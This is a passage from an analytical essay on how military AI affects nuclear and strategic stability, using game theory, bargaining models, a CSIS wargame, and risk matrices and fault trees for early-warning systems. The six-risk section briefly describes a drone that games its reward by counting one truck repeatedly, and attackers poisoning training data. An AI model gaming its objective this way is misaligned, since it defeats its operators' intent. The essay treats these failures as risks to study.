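Game theorists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt. A would prefer to wait, and doesn't only because it doubts that B will. Anything that credibly raises $q$ above one half, such as an inspection or advance notice of a deployment, can stop the race without a threat of punishment.

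Now suppose that fielding alone is worth 4. Fielding gives A an expected payoff of $4q + 1(1-q) = 1 + 3q$, which is larger than the $3q$ from waiting whatever the value of $q$. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Reassurance no longer works, because even if A is certain that B will wait, A gets 4 by fielding and only 3 by waiting.

If fielding alone has a payoff of $t$, waiting is best for A only when its confidence $q$ that B will also wait exceeds $1/(4-t)$. At $t = 2.5$, A needs to be more than two-thirds confident. At $t = 3$, even certainty that B will wait would not make waiting the better choice. Confidence-building measures can therefore become less effective as the advantage from a temporary lead grows, even before the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

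Most people who hold this position write as if governments are playing the assurance game, although they don't use these payoffs. Garcia blames secrecy for the worst-case assumptions that feed the race, and recommends transparency and confidence-building measures. Those remedies make sense if governments race mainly out of fear. Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2025) similarly describe uncertainty driving reciprocal investment, and propose a voluntary consortium to set shared standards for testing. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, trace arms control to Thomas Schelling's idea that adversaries in war can still share some interests.

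There is also a technical reason to think a country gains little by fielding such weapons alone. Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2024) point out that the software is largely open, the engineers are not scarce and the chips are ordinary. Shield AI's V-Bat, a drone that can fly in autonomous swarms, used a chip with about one forty-eighth of the performance that then triggered American export controls. If a rival can copy a system quickly, a lead in such weapons won't last long.

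The Federation of American Scientists is less sure that this will continue, and thinks it depends on what leaders believe about AI progress. If they expect gradual progress that spreads widely, they face something like ordinary technological competition. But leaders who believe a rival could gain a permanent and decisive lead have reason to weaken safety rules, deploy early or even sabotage the rival's laboratories. This is true even if the belief is false, because leaders act on the outcomes they expect.

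Permanence matters for another reason. Even in a prisoner's dilemma, two states can sustain restraint if they play repeatedly. Suppose each values next year's payoff at $\delta$ times this year's, and each would respond to a single violation by fielding every year from then on. Waiting is worthwhile if

$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \ge 4 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}, \quad \text{that is, if } \delta \ge \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

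Governments that care even moderately about the future would pass this test. But the threat works only if each government can detect a violation and still respond to it, and if one gains a permanent lead, the others can't respond. Violations are also hard to detect in software. Fujimoto and Benz recall that inspectors under a Cold War missile treaty measured neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical, but they know of no comparable measurement for AI systems.

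An arms race doesn't show which game states are playing, because both games can end with every state fielding military AI. A better test would be how a government responds to credible evidence that its rival is holding back. If it slows down, it was probably racing out of fear, but if it speeds up, reassurance was the wrong way to restrain it.

### Finding weapons that are meant to survive

States protect their second-strike forces by hardening silos, hiding submarines and moving mobile missiles. AI does little to overcome hardening, but it may help an attacker search for submarines and mobile missiles. *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, argues that new sensors and big-data analysis may expose both, so that states can no longer assure retaliation.

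AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* explains that mobile missile launchers are hard to locate for long enough to hit, but easy to destroy once an attacker has accurate and current positions. The attacker would have to follow all of them in real time and destroy them within minutes. A working missile defence would make the attacker's task easier, since it could stop some of the missiles that survived.

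The chance of destroying an entire arsenal depends heavily on its size. If an attacker destroys each launcher with probability $p$, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all $m$ launchers is $p^m$. If better tracking raises $p$ from 0.80 to 0.95, the chance of destroying all of 20 launchers rises from about 1 per cent to 36 per cent, but the chance of destroying all of 200 is still only about 1 in 30,000. The outcomes probably wouldn't be independent, because the same software would track every launcher. A flaw in it or a good decoy could save many launchers at once, and a breakthrough could expose many.

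The tracking system can make nuclear war likelier even if it is not good enough to disarm anyone. An attacker that cannot be sure of success will usually hesitate, and 36 per cent is a terrible gamble when failure could mean losing several cities. But the defender has to plan around what the attacker might believe. A government that fears for its missiles may disperse them, raise their alert level or prepare to launch on warning, and in a crisis it faces pressure to use them before they are destroyed. The attacker can see these preparations and may conclude that a nuclear strike is coming, which gives it a reason to go first.

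SIPRI sees some signs of this fear and thinks concern about advanced American conventional weapons is probably one reason for China's nuclear build-up. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* describes why China might worry. China relies heavily on mobile missiles because its six missile submarines are far noisier than American and Russian ones, and its few nuclear-capable bombers are poorly suited to reaching the United States. Russia's revised nuclear doctrine of 2024 added uncrewed aircraft to the aerospace attacks that could prompt nuclear use.

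The argument is much weaker for submarines. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) examined the technologies that might reveal them and found that only one, AI processing of passive sonar signals, could improve detection. He considers the improvement incremental and thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. SIPRI likewise expects key parts of the largest and most varied arsenals to remain survivable in the near term.

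Smaller nuclear forces, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, seem more vulnerable. Better surveillance erodes the secrecy that, in Bennett's view, protected the Indian and Pakistani arsenals in past crises. On the podcast Horns of a Dilemma in May 2026, the political scientist Michael Horowitz also discussed the particular risk that machine-speed conflict poses to states with insecure second-strike forces. The second-strike argument therefore seems strongest for states with few places to hide their weapons, and fairly weak as an explanation of how the United States or Russia could lose its entire deterrent.

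### Spread to armed groups

The cheap chips and open software that make a technical lead short-lived also make the technology hard to contain. Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2024) cite a 2023 count of at least 24 models of loitering munition (a weapon that circles until it finds a target and then crashes into it) across 16 countries. They expect autonomous weapons to spread to many armies regardless of controls on hardware. Armed groups could then easily buy, steal or assemble their own.

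An armed group can affect relations between states without defeating one. After gunmen attacked India's parliament in December 2001, India blamed groups based in Pakistan, and the two nuclear powers massed troops on their border for months. Autonomous weapons could make such attacks easier to carry out from a distance and leave fewer captured attackers to question. A government under pressure to respond would then have to guess whether a rival was behind the attack. A group that wanted a war between two states might try to cause that confusion deliberately.

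Simmons-Edler and colleagues think the main constraint on these weapons will be the quality of the military data used to train them. Armed groups have less of this data than states do, which may slow the weapons' spread. Protecting trained models and military datasets may therefore work better than restricting chips, although a group that needs only a crude weapon may not need much data.

### Limits before proof

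The evidence for most of these mechanisms is incomplete, but some holders of this position argue that governments should set limits anyway. They reason that governments can relax an unnecessary limit later but cannot undo a nuclear war. A small annual risk is hard to estimate from a few peaceful years, so decisive evidence might come only with the disaster. Systems also become harder to remove once forces have bought them, trained on them and planned around them. Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2024) therefore want governments to set limits before deployment, and Garcia warns that time to set effective rules is running out.

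The Federation of American Scientists makes a more cautious case, warning that waiting for definitive evidence may itself carry risks. It tells policymakers to ask whether the evidence will arrive in time to change course and whether anyone could produce it sooner. The case for early limits then depends partly on how long the research would take.

A serious objection to the precautionary argument is that it would rule out too much, because almost any military technology could contribute to an irreversible disaster by some path. It would have ruled out early-warning satellites, since one produced the false alarm that Petrov faced, yet such satellites can also reassure leaders that no attack is under way. Limits also risk irreversible harm. A state that rejects better warning software might launch in response to an error that the software would have caught. The Federation of American Scientists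 itself warns that "better safe than sorry" thinking can lead officials to escalate in a crisis. For example, a leader who fears a disarming strike can use precaution to justify firing first.

Defenders can reply by narrowing the principle so that precaution decides the matter only when someone can describe a credible path to irreversible harm, the benefits lost by waiting are modest or recoverable, and evidence is unlikely to arrive in time. The narrower principle would not apply to software that predicts when trucks will need repair. It would support a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, at least for states whose forces could survive an attack and retaliate later. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) reports that very few scholars advocate automating nuclear use, although one argument for it is that faster and stealthier weapons leave too little time for a human response.

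The proposals from people who hold this view mostly fit this narrower principle. Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2025) would ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons and from commanding human soldiers, but for many other systems they ask for shared testing standards that governments can revise. The reply works well for clear cases like those two bans, but less well for early warning, where better software might prevent a false alarm or cause one. Adopting the software and rejecting it could both lead to irreversible harm, so a government still has to compare probabilities.

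That comparison may change with experience, since Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, suggests that the relationship between AI and stability may shift as people learn more about the systems. A limit that still allows testing would preserve some of the learning that a ban on all use would prevent. A state that limits itself alone also risks the payoff of 0 in the racing game, so precaution supports mutual limits more strongly than unilateral ones. If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, mutual limits would need inspection and penalties as well as promises.

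## The case that the effects are modest or even steadying

People who argue for early limits on military AI assume that it will change war enough to be worth restraining. Some analysts doubt this because they expect armed forces to adopt AI slowly and find it hard to use well against an enemy. Others expect AI to matter, but think it could steady relations between states by giving leaders better information. These views are hard to reconcile, since AI that changes little can't do much to steady relations either. The two groups mainly share a suspicion that the evidence doesn't yet justify the alarm.

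### Cheap prediction, scarce judgement

In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) give an economic reason to doubt that military AI will have large effects. Machine learning makes prediction easier. By prediction they mean filling in missing information, such as whether a blurred shape in a satellite image is a missile launcher. But a decision also needs good data, a judgement about which outcomes matter, and an action. Just as cheaper bread makes people want more butter, easier prediction makes armed forces need more data and judgement, and both are often lacking in war.

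An officer watching for missile attacks faces a simple version of the problem. Let $p$ be the probability that an apparent attack is real, $L$ the loss from ignoring a real attack, and $C$ the loss from responding to a false one. Responding has the lower expected loss when

$$pL > (1-p)C, \quad \text{that is, when } p > \frac{C}{C+L}.$$

Software can estimate $p$, but it can't find $C$ and $L$ in the data because they depend on what a government values. If officials think a mistaken response is nine times as bad as a missed attack, they should wait until $p$ exceeds 0.9. If they think the two are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. Officials can set this threshold in advance and have a machine apply it thousands of times when cases are alike, but when every case is different, each new prediction needs another human decision.

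Their earlier essay, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), sorts military tasks by the quality of the data and the difficulty of the judgement.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goals** | Machines do well: logistics, administration | Automation is risky: targeting errors |
| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines work together: intelligence, planning | People do better: strategy, command |

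Peacetime office work suits automation because it produces millions of records and its goals seldom change. Enemies hide, lie and adapt, which makes war harder to automate. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect a clever enemy to change the problem if a machine becomes good at solving it.

Goldfarb and Lindsay use this reasoning to question the claim that replacing soldiers with AI will speed up operations and make inadvertent escalation more likely. They expect armed forces to need more educated people, and junior officers to make more political decisions. This is only mildly reassuring, because they also expect wars to drag on without a clear result while each side uses disinformation to attack the other's judgement and split its alliances. A longer war gives other states more time to join in, so AI could make war harder to contain even if it doesn't transform the fighting.

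### Bargaining with an uncertain rival

*The More Dismal Science* (Lindsay 2024) uses the bargaining model of war to examine how AI affects the decision to fight. Suppose two states, A and B, dispute territory worth 1. A would win a war with probability $p$, and war would cost A $c_A$ and B $c_B$. Both prefer a peaceful split to war if it gives A a share between $p - c_A$ and $p + c_B$. Better military AI for A raises $p$, which shifts that range without narrowing it. B has to concede more, but neither side has a reason to fight as long as both know the new $p$.

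They may not know it. If A thinks its chance of winning is $p_A$ and B thinks A's chance is $p_B$, an acceptable split exists only when

$$p_A - p_B \le c_A + c_B.$$

If war would cost each side 0.1 of the territory's value, A and B can disagree about A's chance of winning by up to 20 percentage points and still reach a settlement. If A puts its chance at 70 per cent and B puts A's chance at 45 per cent, A demands at least 0.6 of the territory and B offers at most 0.55, so they cannot agree.

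AI can affect both sides of this inequality. Better intelligence may reduce the disagreement, but secret software may increase it, and Lindsay points out that a state often can't reveal a capability without helping its rival counter it. Robots lower the costs of war when they replace soldiers and raise them when they cause more destruction. Threats made with machines are also harder to interpret, because the target can't tell whether a government sent machines because they are effective or because it won't risk its own people.

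Lindsay concludes that the effect on national security is indeterminate, which does not mean it is small. In the model, AI could greatly increase the risk of war, greatly reduce it, or have two large effects that cancel out. Showing that the effects are modest therefore requires evidence about how armed forces actually use AI.

### Slow adoption

Drones provide some of that evidence. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, draws on his time as an Army aviation officer and on interviews, including with people who have worked in Ukraine. He finds more continuity with earlier weapons than the phrase "killer robots" suggests. Most of the small drones in Ukraine are only as effective as their pilots. Some can now keep flying towards a chosen target after losing the radio link, but American weapons have used similar ideas for decades. Scale and price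 have changed more. One Ukrainian company sells an AI guidance module for $300.

Small drones can't carry much computing power, and Steckler reports that the best object-detection models perform about 30 per cent worse on portable hardware than in the laboratory. Training data are also scarce. The self-driving car company Waymo has more than 500,000 hours of driving data from the places where its cars operate, but still uses remote human operators for difficult situations. No army has comparable data from its next battlefield, where the enemy will also try to fool the software. Steckler mentions US Marines who got past an AI camera by hiding under cardboard boxes or disguising themselves as trees.

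Other barriers are institutional. The US Army took twelve years to replace its physical fitness test, and using autonomous drones to full effect would require changes to doctrine, training, units and supply. Steckler judges that AI has greatly increased the speed and scale of American strikes on Iran without bringing strategic success.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar argument about the whole economy in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish inventing AI methods from building useful applications and from adopting those applications, and they expect adoption to take decades. Electric power took nearly forty years to show up in productivity statistics because factory owners first had to redesign their factories around it. They expect AI to spread even more slowly in uses where errors are dangerous. For example,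 a hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in use. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude military AI from their analysis, so anyone who applies their view to war needs a further argument. Sullivan (2026), in *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology*, thinks their view does not extend to war. A hospital that buys a bad tool may face lawsuits, and a company may lose customers. When military AI fails, much of the harm falls on taxpayers, soldiers and foreign civilians, and secrecy hides the failure from people who might demand a correction. Rivalry also encourages militaries to rush. In its AI strategy, the Pentagon declares that "speed wins" and threatens to review the funding of exercises that make no meaningful use of AI.

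Defenders of the modest-effects view can reply that armies may buy software quickly without using it well. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours. Armies also suffer from some failures themselves. An army whose drones miss their targets loses drones and perhaps battles, so it has reason to fix them or stop using them.

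This reply works for frequent failures but is much weaker for software that fails only when two nuclear powers are close to war, because years of exercises may give officers no reason to distrust the software. Slow adoption may therefore limit AI's effect on ordinary fighting but do little to prevent the rare accidents that matter most for relations between states.

Steckler's argument has another limit, because he thinks a total war against an equal opponent would remove most of the barriers, though some technical and industrial problems would remain. The modest-effects view is therefore most convincing about peacetime and limited wars, and least convincing about the course of a major war.

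### Hype as a cause of the race

If AI changes war slowly, the rush to acquire it needs explaining. Just Security's *Artificial Urgency*, a commentary on the 2026 REAIM summit in A Coruña, blames marketing and public boasting by governments. It complains that participants kept recommending "AI solutions" without saying what they were or which problems they solved. A recommendation to shorten military procurement came out of the opening plenary, whose title in the REAIM (2026) programme included "Artificial General Intelligence" and "Human Control". *Artificial Urgency* calls the fear of falling behind "fabricated" and defends slow procurement because it gives engineers time to check that systems work.

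In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Lonergan (2025) also sees a great deal of hype, such as the idea that a rival's work on superintelligent AI could open a window for a disarming preventive strike. The defence analyst Paul Scharre, in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, disputes the phrase "arms race" because AI accounts for only about 1 per cent of the American defence budget. He instead describes militaries competing to adopt the technology successfully.

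Hype can change how officials play the racing game. If they believe that fielding a system alone is worth 4 when it is really worth 2, they will behave as though they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and correcting their belief would make reassurance useful again. But an exaggerated technology can still be dangerous. *Artificial Urgency* warns about forces using immature systems in war, and its doubts about what AI can do strengthen that warning.

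### What AI agents change

Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote before chatbots came into general use. AI agents in late 2026 can plan a long project, write software for it and carry it out with little supervision. When a commander asks an agent for courses of action, it has to weigh some outcomes against others, which is part of what Goldfarb and Lindsay meant by judgement.

The argument that data limits what military AI can do holds up fairly well. An AI agent can read more intercepted messages than any staff, but it can't learn of a decision that a rival leader hasn't yet made, and the rival can still plant false messages.

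Their point about judgement now depends more on politics than on technology. An agent can propose values for $C$ and $L$, and may apply them more consistently than a tired officer. Humans still choose the values because governments want them to. Governments will probably keep it that way for nuclear weapons, as AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues. An elected leader who proposed to trust AI with nuclear war could expect to lose office, and authoritarian leaders are even less inclined to share power. China's command rules, for example, reserve the authority to launch for the chairman of its Central Military Commission. Decisions to raise an alert level or move a ship attract much less attention, and officers may delegate more of them to AI than their governments realise.

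The argument that militaries will adopt AI slowly has weakened most for software. Steckler cites an official who said that the American targeting system Maven went from processing 1,000 targets a day to 5,000 after it incorporated the language model Claude. Smaller states can license such models instead of building their own, according to a Belfer Center paper. Perry World House's *AI on the Frontline* reports that India deployed its Akashteer air-defence system in 2024 before it had finished writing the procedures for using it.

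The modest-effects view is therefore more convincing for robots than for AI used in headquarters. That weakness matters because crises depend heavily on what leaders believe, and leaders get those beliefs from headquarters. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years, which would make most arguments about its limits irrelevant. Even then, people would have to build the drones and reorganise the units, but AI advice could improve without waiting for either.

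Several observations would count against the modest-effects view. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect AI to increase the need for human judgement, so a force that cut its planning staff sharply and still made good decisions against a capable enemy would be evidence against this. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. If it did, that would suggest AI can predict war better than they suppose. The most direct evidence would be a government changing its nuclear alert posture, or giving up a demand, mainly because of a rival's AI.

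### Clearer warning

The argument that military AI could have a steadying effect depends on the AI working well. It starts from better situational awareness, which governments listed among AI's benefits when they gave their views to the UN Secretary-General. War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024) argues that AI could improve early warning and make second-strike forces more resilient if governments implement it properly. A RAND paper, as summarised in Innovation Toronto's *Could Nuclear Stability Be Upended by Artificial Intelligence*, adds that better analysis of a rival's actions could prevent misreadings that lead to escalation.

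Suppose, for illustration, that one in every 1,000 suspicious events is a real attack, and that a warning system flags 99 per cent of real attacks and 1 per cent of harmless events. It will raise about ten false alarms for each true one, so any given alarm has about a 9 per cent chance of being real. If better software cuts the share of harmless events it flags to 0.1 per cent, the system will raise about one false alarm for each true one, and that chance will rise to about 50 per cent.

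Leaders now face a tenth as many false alarms, but have more reason to believe each one. The danger from false alarms still falls unless leaders become at least ten times as likely to act on each one. It seems reasonable to hope they won't if they had been checking every alarm carefully. That hope is less safe if they had been ignoring the system because it gave so many false alarms, and now begin to trust it.

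CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* argues that because wars are rare, software trained on past military movements should usually classify extra reconnaissance flights as routine rather than as the start of a war. The same tendency could make it miss a real attack. Egypt held repeated exercises before it attacked Israel in 1973, and Israeli analysts had grown used to them.

### A wargame with 29 players

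CSIS also ran one of the few experiments on the subject. In early 2023 it recruited 29 people with at least ten years of national security experience to play advisers to Green State, a nuclear power. Green's ally was in a territorial dispute with another nuclear power, Purple State. CSIS randomly assigned the players to two groups, one that received an intelligence estimate of Purple's AI capabilities and one that was told Purple had AI but not how Purple used it. Everything else was the same, including Purple's moves, which the organisers had scripted to become steadily more aggressive.

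In the first round, players chose three responses from a menu of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options. In later rounds, Purple attacked the ally, then struck Green's own early-warning radars and bomber bases with conventional weapons. The two groups did not differ significantly in their crisis strategy, their choice of targets in Purple's military network, or their rating of the risk of nuclear escalation. The only significant difference came after the attack on Green. Players who knew about Purple's AI chose limited strikes, while those who didn't know chose harder ones, though still without nuclear weapons. Some players in the group that didn't know argued that a strong blow would end the fighting sooner.

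CSIS takes the results as evidence against the idea that AI is inherently escalatory, and concludes that AI is as likely to steady a crisis as to destabilise it. That conclusion is too strong for the experiment. Both groups faced a rival with AI, so the experiment tested the effect of knowing about the rival's AI, not the effect of the AI itself. CSIS recommends adding a group that faces a rival without AI. With 29 players in two groups, only a very large difference of roughly one standard deviation would have had an 80 per cent chance of reaching statistical significance. The players also used no AI, and Purple could not react to them, so the game left out machine advice and automated systems that respond to each other.

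The one significant result also calls for some caution, because CSIS reports six main comparisons. Even if none of the differences were real, there would be about a 26 per cent chance that at least one would reach significance, assuming the tests were independent. But the result fits the bargaining model, in which uncertainty about a rival makes agreement harder. It modestly supports telling rivals something about one's AI, and CSIS recommends that officials hold talks before a crisis begins on how automation affects escalation.

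### Verification and precision

AI could also help states check that others are keeping arms agreements. Software can search satellite images for new silos far faster than human analysts can, which would make restraint in the repeated racing game easier to sustain. It would help less with limits on AI itself, and even for missiles it carries a risk, because a state that can count a rival's mobile launchers every day is closer to being able to destroy them. Inspectors may need only an occasional count, whereas an attacker needs current positions, so an agreement could try to allow counting without allowing constant tracking. But a state with tracking software would find it hard to prove that it was only counting.

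Greater precision can likewise be steadying or destabilizing. A missile that hits a radar and spares the barracks beside it gives the enemy less reason to retaliate heavily, and the enemy is more likely to recognize a limited strike as limited. But precision also makes it easier to attack command posts and nuclear forces with conventional weapons. It is therefore most likely to be steadying when neither side can hit the other's second-strike force.

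*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that states with more confidence in their second-strike nuclear forces have less reason to take dangerous risks with AI. A less confident state might put unproven warning software into service because it fears a surprise attack. The governments that most need better warning may therefore be the least able to introduce it carefully.

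Critics doubt that better information will reach leaders in a usable form. Sethi, in *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability*, accepts that AI can improve intelligence but warns that its speed and errors create new paths to unintended nuclear escalation. Zatsepina adds that opaque and biased software can distort how nuclear powers read each other. The problem gets worse during fighting. Some of the CSIS players worried that if Purple's communications were cut, its software would give outdated advice, so the information that steadies a crisis might be lost once strikes began.

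Supporters can answer that these are failures of design and training, and that human analysts also make mistakes when they are rushed or cut off. This is fair, but it depends heavily on the words "properly implemented". If supporters can attribute every failure to improper implementation, no evidence could refute their claim. To make it testable, they would have to say in advance which systems they expect to help and under what conditions.

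An armed force could test early-warning software fairly simply by running it alongside the existing system for several years. It would record how often each system raised a false alarm or missed a simulated attack, and how long officers took to reject the false alarms. More false alarms with the new software, or more officers accepting them, would count against the steadying view. So would evidence that states put their nuclear forces on higher alert in response to a rival's better surveillance. A third test could be a larger version of the CSIS game that included players whose rival had no AI, to see whether they were the most restrained.

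## The case for basing policy on structured risk assessment

UNIDIR, the Stockholm institute SIPRI and many participants in the REAIM summits think military AI's effects on peace depend on how it is used, so governments should assess each use and make their rules as strict as the risk requires. Persi Paoli and colleagues call military AI "a reality that must be neither overhyped nor underestimated". Early-warning software, for example, can prevent a false alarm or cause one, and software that counts a rival's missile launchers can help an inspector or an attacker. A single verdict on military AI would have to average over cases like these.

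GC REAIM wants assessments to be more thorough for systems that cause more concern, and to follow a standard format compatible with civilian ones. It also proposes a database of AI capabilities to help states decide which uses to permit and which to prohibit. It cites a framework by Meerveld and Lindelauf that distinguishes 75 military contexts, each with its own requirements. A single rule for all 75 would probably be too strict for truck maintenance or too lax for missile warning.

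People who want to base policy on structured risk assessment can disagree about how dangerous military AI is, because their view is about procedure. But the view assumes that assessors can usually tell a dangerous use from a harmless one before anything has gone wrong. GC REAIM, which holds this view, doesn't rely on that assumption in the gravest case. It wants a legally binding commitment that humans will keep the decision to use nuclear weapons, regardless of the result of any assessment.

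### Six kinds of risk

*AI and International Security*, a 2023 UNIDIR report by Puscas, sorts the risks into two clusters of three, the first covering ways the technology can fail and the second covering harm to relations between states.

**Safety** risks are failures that nobody intended. Some come from brittleness, as when software trained on thousands of pictures of ships can't recognise one in unusual weather. Others arise because designers find it hard to specify what they want. If they reward a drone for each military truck it detects, it may learn to circle one truck and count it repeatedly.

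**Cybersecurity** risks come from attackers, who may steal information about the model, corrupt its data or inputs, or feed it inputs that use up its computing power. In one experiment, researchers printed a plastic turtle that an image classifier misclassified as a rifle. Puscas considers some of these weaknesses practically impossible to remove, because retraining a model to resist one attack often leaves it open to others. Attacks by third parties may be the main worry for relations between states. A saboteur who swapped the "enemy" and "non-enemy" labels in a drone's data could cause a strike on civilian buses, and neither government would know whom to blame.

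Human–machine interaction can cause accidents even when the software works as designed. Operators may trust a system too much and miss its errors, which is known as automation bias, or trust it too little and ignore good advice.

**Miscalculation** means acting on a wrong reading of a rival or a battlefield. Puscas is concerned here about language models that summarise intelligence and tools that predict an enemy's next move. By one estimate, open sources account for 80 to 90 per cent of intelligence work in many countries, so AI-generated fakes on the public internet could end up in a briefing for a head of government. One expert she interviewed suggested telling leaders whether AI wrote the report they are reading.

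Escalation can be deliberate, inadvertent or accidental. Puscas notes that accidental wars have been fairly rare because leaders in a tense crisis have usually looked for a way out, which automated systems might not do.

**Proliferation** includes the spread of AI itself and its use by people seeking other weapons. In 2022, for example, researchers showed that drug-discovery software could design toxic molecules.

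These six categories are a useful checklist, but they overlap, as Puscas stresses. The first three are mostly causes, while miscalculation and escalation are mostly consequences. For example, an attacker could poison a dataset, giving an officer a false picture of the enemy and leading a government to order a strike. An assessor who added up scores for each category would count the resulting war three times. Puscas deliberately doesn't rank the categories, and she gives no probabilities, so her taxonomy identifies risks without assessing them.

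### The ten-step road map

Two years later, Persi Paoli and colleagues proposed what governments should do about such risks.

| Step | Level | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | UN | Start a permanent process to agree principles and confidence-building measures |
| 2 | Regional | Discuss military AI in existing regional organisations |
| 3 | Regional | Exchange lessons between regions |
| 4 | National | Write a strategy for AI in defence |
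| 5 | National | Set up review bodies and require risk assessments in procurement |
| 6 | National | Keep logs, report malfunctions and investigate accidents |
| 7 | National | Check, update and protect data |
| 8 | National | Assess risks continuously, from design to retirement |
| 9 | National | Train personnel, including in how the system was tested |
| 10 | National | Revise doctrine and rules of engagement |

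Steps 5 and 8 call for assessment directly. Step 6 would supply some of the missing incident data, and under step 1 states could report accidents and near misses to each other. Serious failures are rare, so armed forces would learn from them faster by sharing reports than by relying only on their own. But a government would have to tell its rivals where its software fails, so states would probably start with minor incidents.

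The road map doesn't specify how to assess a system or how much risk is too much. A ministry could follow all ten steps with a one-page form or with a team of engineers working for a year. The choice of method therefore matters a great deal, and the common methods have different weaknesses.

### Likelihood and severity on a grid

The simplest method is a risk matrix. Assessors score each scenario for likelihood and severity, usually from 1 to 5, and find the cell where the two scores meet. The cells are colored to show which scenarios require action (red) and which don't (green). The method is popular because it requires only a list of scenarios and a few informed people.

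Its main fault is that the bands are wide. Suppose likelihood 2 means a chance of 0.1 to 1 per cent a year, likelihood 3 means 1 to 10 per cent, and severity 4 means between 10,000 and a million deaths. A war with a 0.9 per cent chance of killing 900,000 people scores 2 for likelihood and 4 for severity. A war with a 1.1 per cent chance of killing 11,000 scores 3 and 4, so it ranks higher, even though the first war is almost as likely and would kill about eighty times as many people.

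Assessors can also change a rating by changing how they describe the scenario. If they split a path to war with a 5 per cent chance into ten variants of half a per cent each, each variant gets a likelihood rating of 2 instead of 3, even though the overall chance of war has not changed. An office that wants its system approved will be tempted to do this.

Risk scores depend on who gives them. For *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025) asked experts from government, universities, civil society and industry to rate their concern about the misuse of civilian AI from 0 to 5. Fourteen of fifteen chose 5 for political misuse, such as deception and surveillance. When nearly everyone picks the top score, the scale can't distinguish a serious problem from a catastrophic one. In the discussion afterwards, AI specialists tended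 to stress what was new about the technology, while specialists in a particular threat compared it with earlier technologies and were less impressed. Boulanin and colleagues call this familiarity bias. Even if all the experts answered honestly, a ministry that filled its panel with software engineers might get a different risk matrix from one that invited diplomats.

A risk matrix is good enough for choosing which of fifty systems to examine more closely, but it is a poor basis for deciding what to do about any of them.

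### A fault tree for a false warning

A fault tree starts with one unwanted event and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Engineers at Bell Laboratories devised the method in the early 1960s to study whether the launch controls of the American Minuteman missile could launch it by accident. If several failures must all happen to cause the event, the analyst joins them with an AND gate and, provided they are independent, multiplies their probabilities. If any one failure is enough, the analyst uses an OR gate and can approximate the total by adding the probabilities, as long as they are small.

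Take as the unwanted event a false attack warning that reaches a national leader. All the numbers that follow are invented. Sensors produce ten false warnings a year. An AI filter stops most of them, but 2 per cent pass. Officers check the ones that pass and miss 10 per cent. The number reaching the leader each year is

$$\lambda = 10 \times 0.02 \times 0.10 = 0.02.$$

If the warnings arrive at random, the chance of at least one in ten years is

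$$1 - e^{-10\lambda} = 1 - e^{-0.2} \approx 18\%.$$

Suppose the filter works so well that officers come to trust it, and their miss rate rises to 50 per cent. Then $\lambda = 0.1$, and the chance over ten years rises to $1 - e^{-1}$, or about 63 per cent. An engineer who tested only the filter would not detect this increase, because the filter itself has not changed.

Such a rise is plausible because the officers would rarely have a false warning to reject. They would see one about every five years, compared with about ten a year before the filter was introduced. Puscas lists long-unpractised skills among the causes of over-reliance on machines, and in 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how better automation leaves people with the hardest tasks and less practice at them.

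The planner needs to know how often the officers miss false warnings that have already fooled the filter. Their record on ordinary false alarms would be misleading, because the filter now removes the easy ones. Real cases occur only once every five years, so collecting twenty would take a century, but the planner could plant twenty realistic false warnings in the officers' normal work. That should be enough to distinguish a miss rate of 10 per cent from one of 50 per cent. If the true rate were 10 per cent, the officers would miss six or more only about 1 per cent of the time, and if it were 50 per cent, they would miss five or fewer only about 2 per cent of the time.

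**What to buy.** The table starts from the bad case, in which officers miss half the warnings they check.

| Safeguard | False warnings reaching the leader per year | Chance of at least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 63% |
| A better filter that passes 1% | 0.05 | 39% |
| Practice that returns the officers' miss rate to 10% | 0.02 | 18% |
| An independent second sensor that catches 80% | 0.02 | 18% |
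| The same sensor, if half the warnings come from a cause that fools it too | 0.06 | 45% |

A contractor would probably offer the better filter, which is the least effective of the first three purchases and might be worse than it looks if officers trusted it even more. The second sensor is as good as practice, but only if it fails for different reasons than the first. For example, a second satellite adds little if both satellites mistake sunlight on clouds for a missile launch.

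The tree also helps the planner decide whether to use the AI filter at all. Without it, officers would check all ten false warnings a year. If constant practice kept their miss rate at 1 per cent, 0.1 false warnings a year would reach the leader, the same as with the filter and complacent officers. If they missed 10 per cent, one a year would reach the leader, and the filter would be a large improvement even with complacent officers. The planner should therefore measure the officers' miss rate before installing the filter, because those used to checking every warning will gradually leave afterwards.

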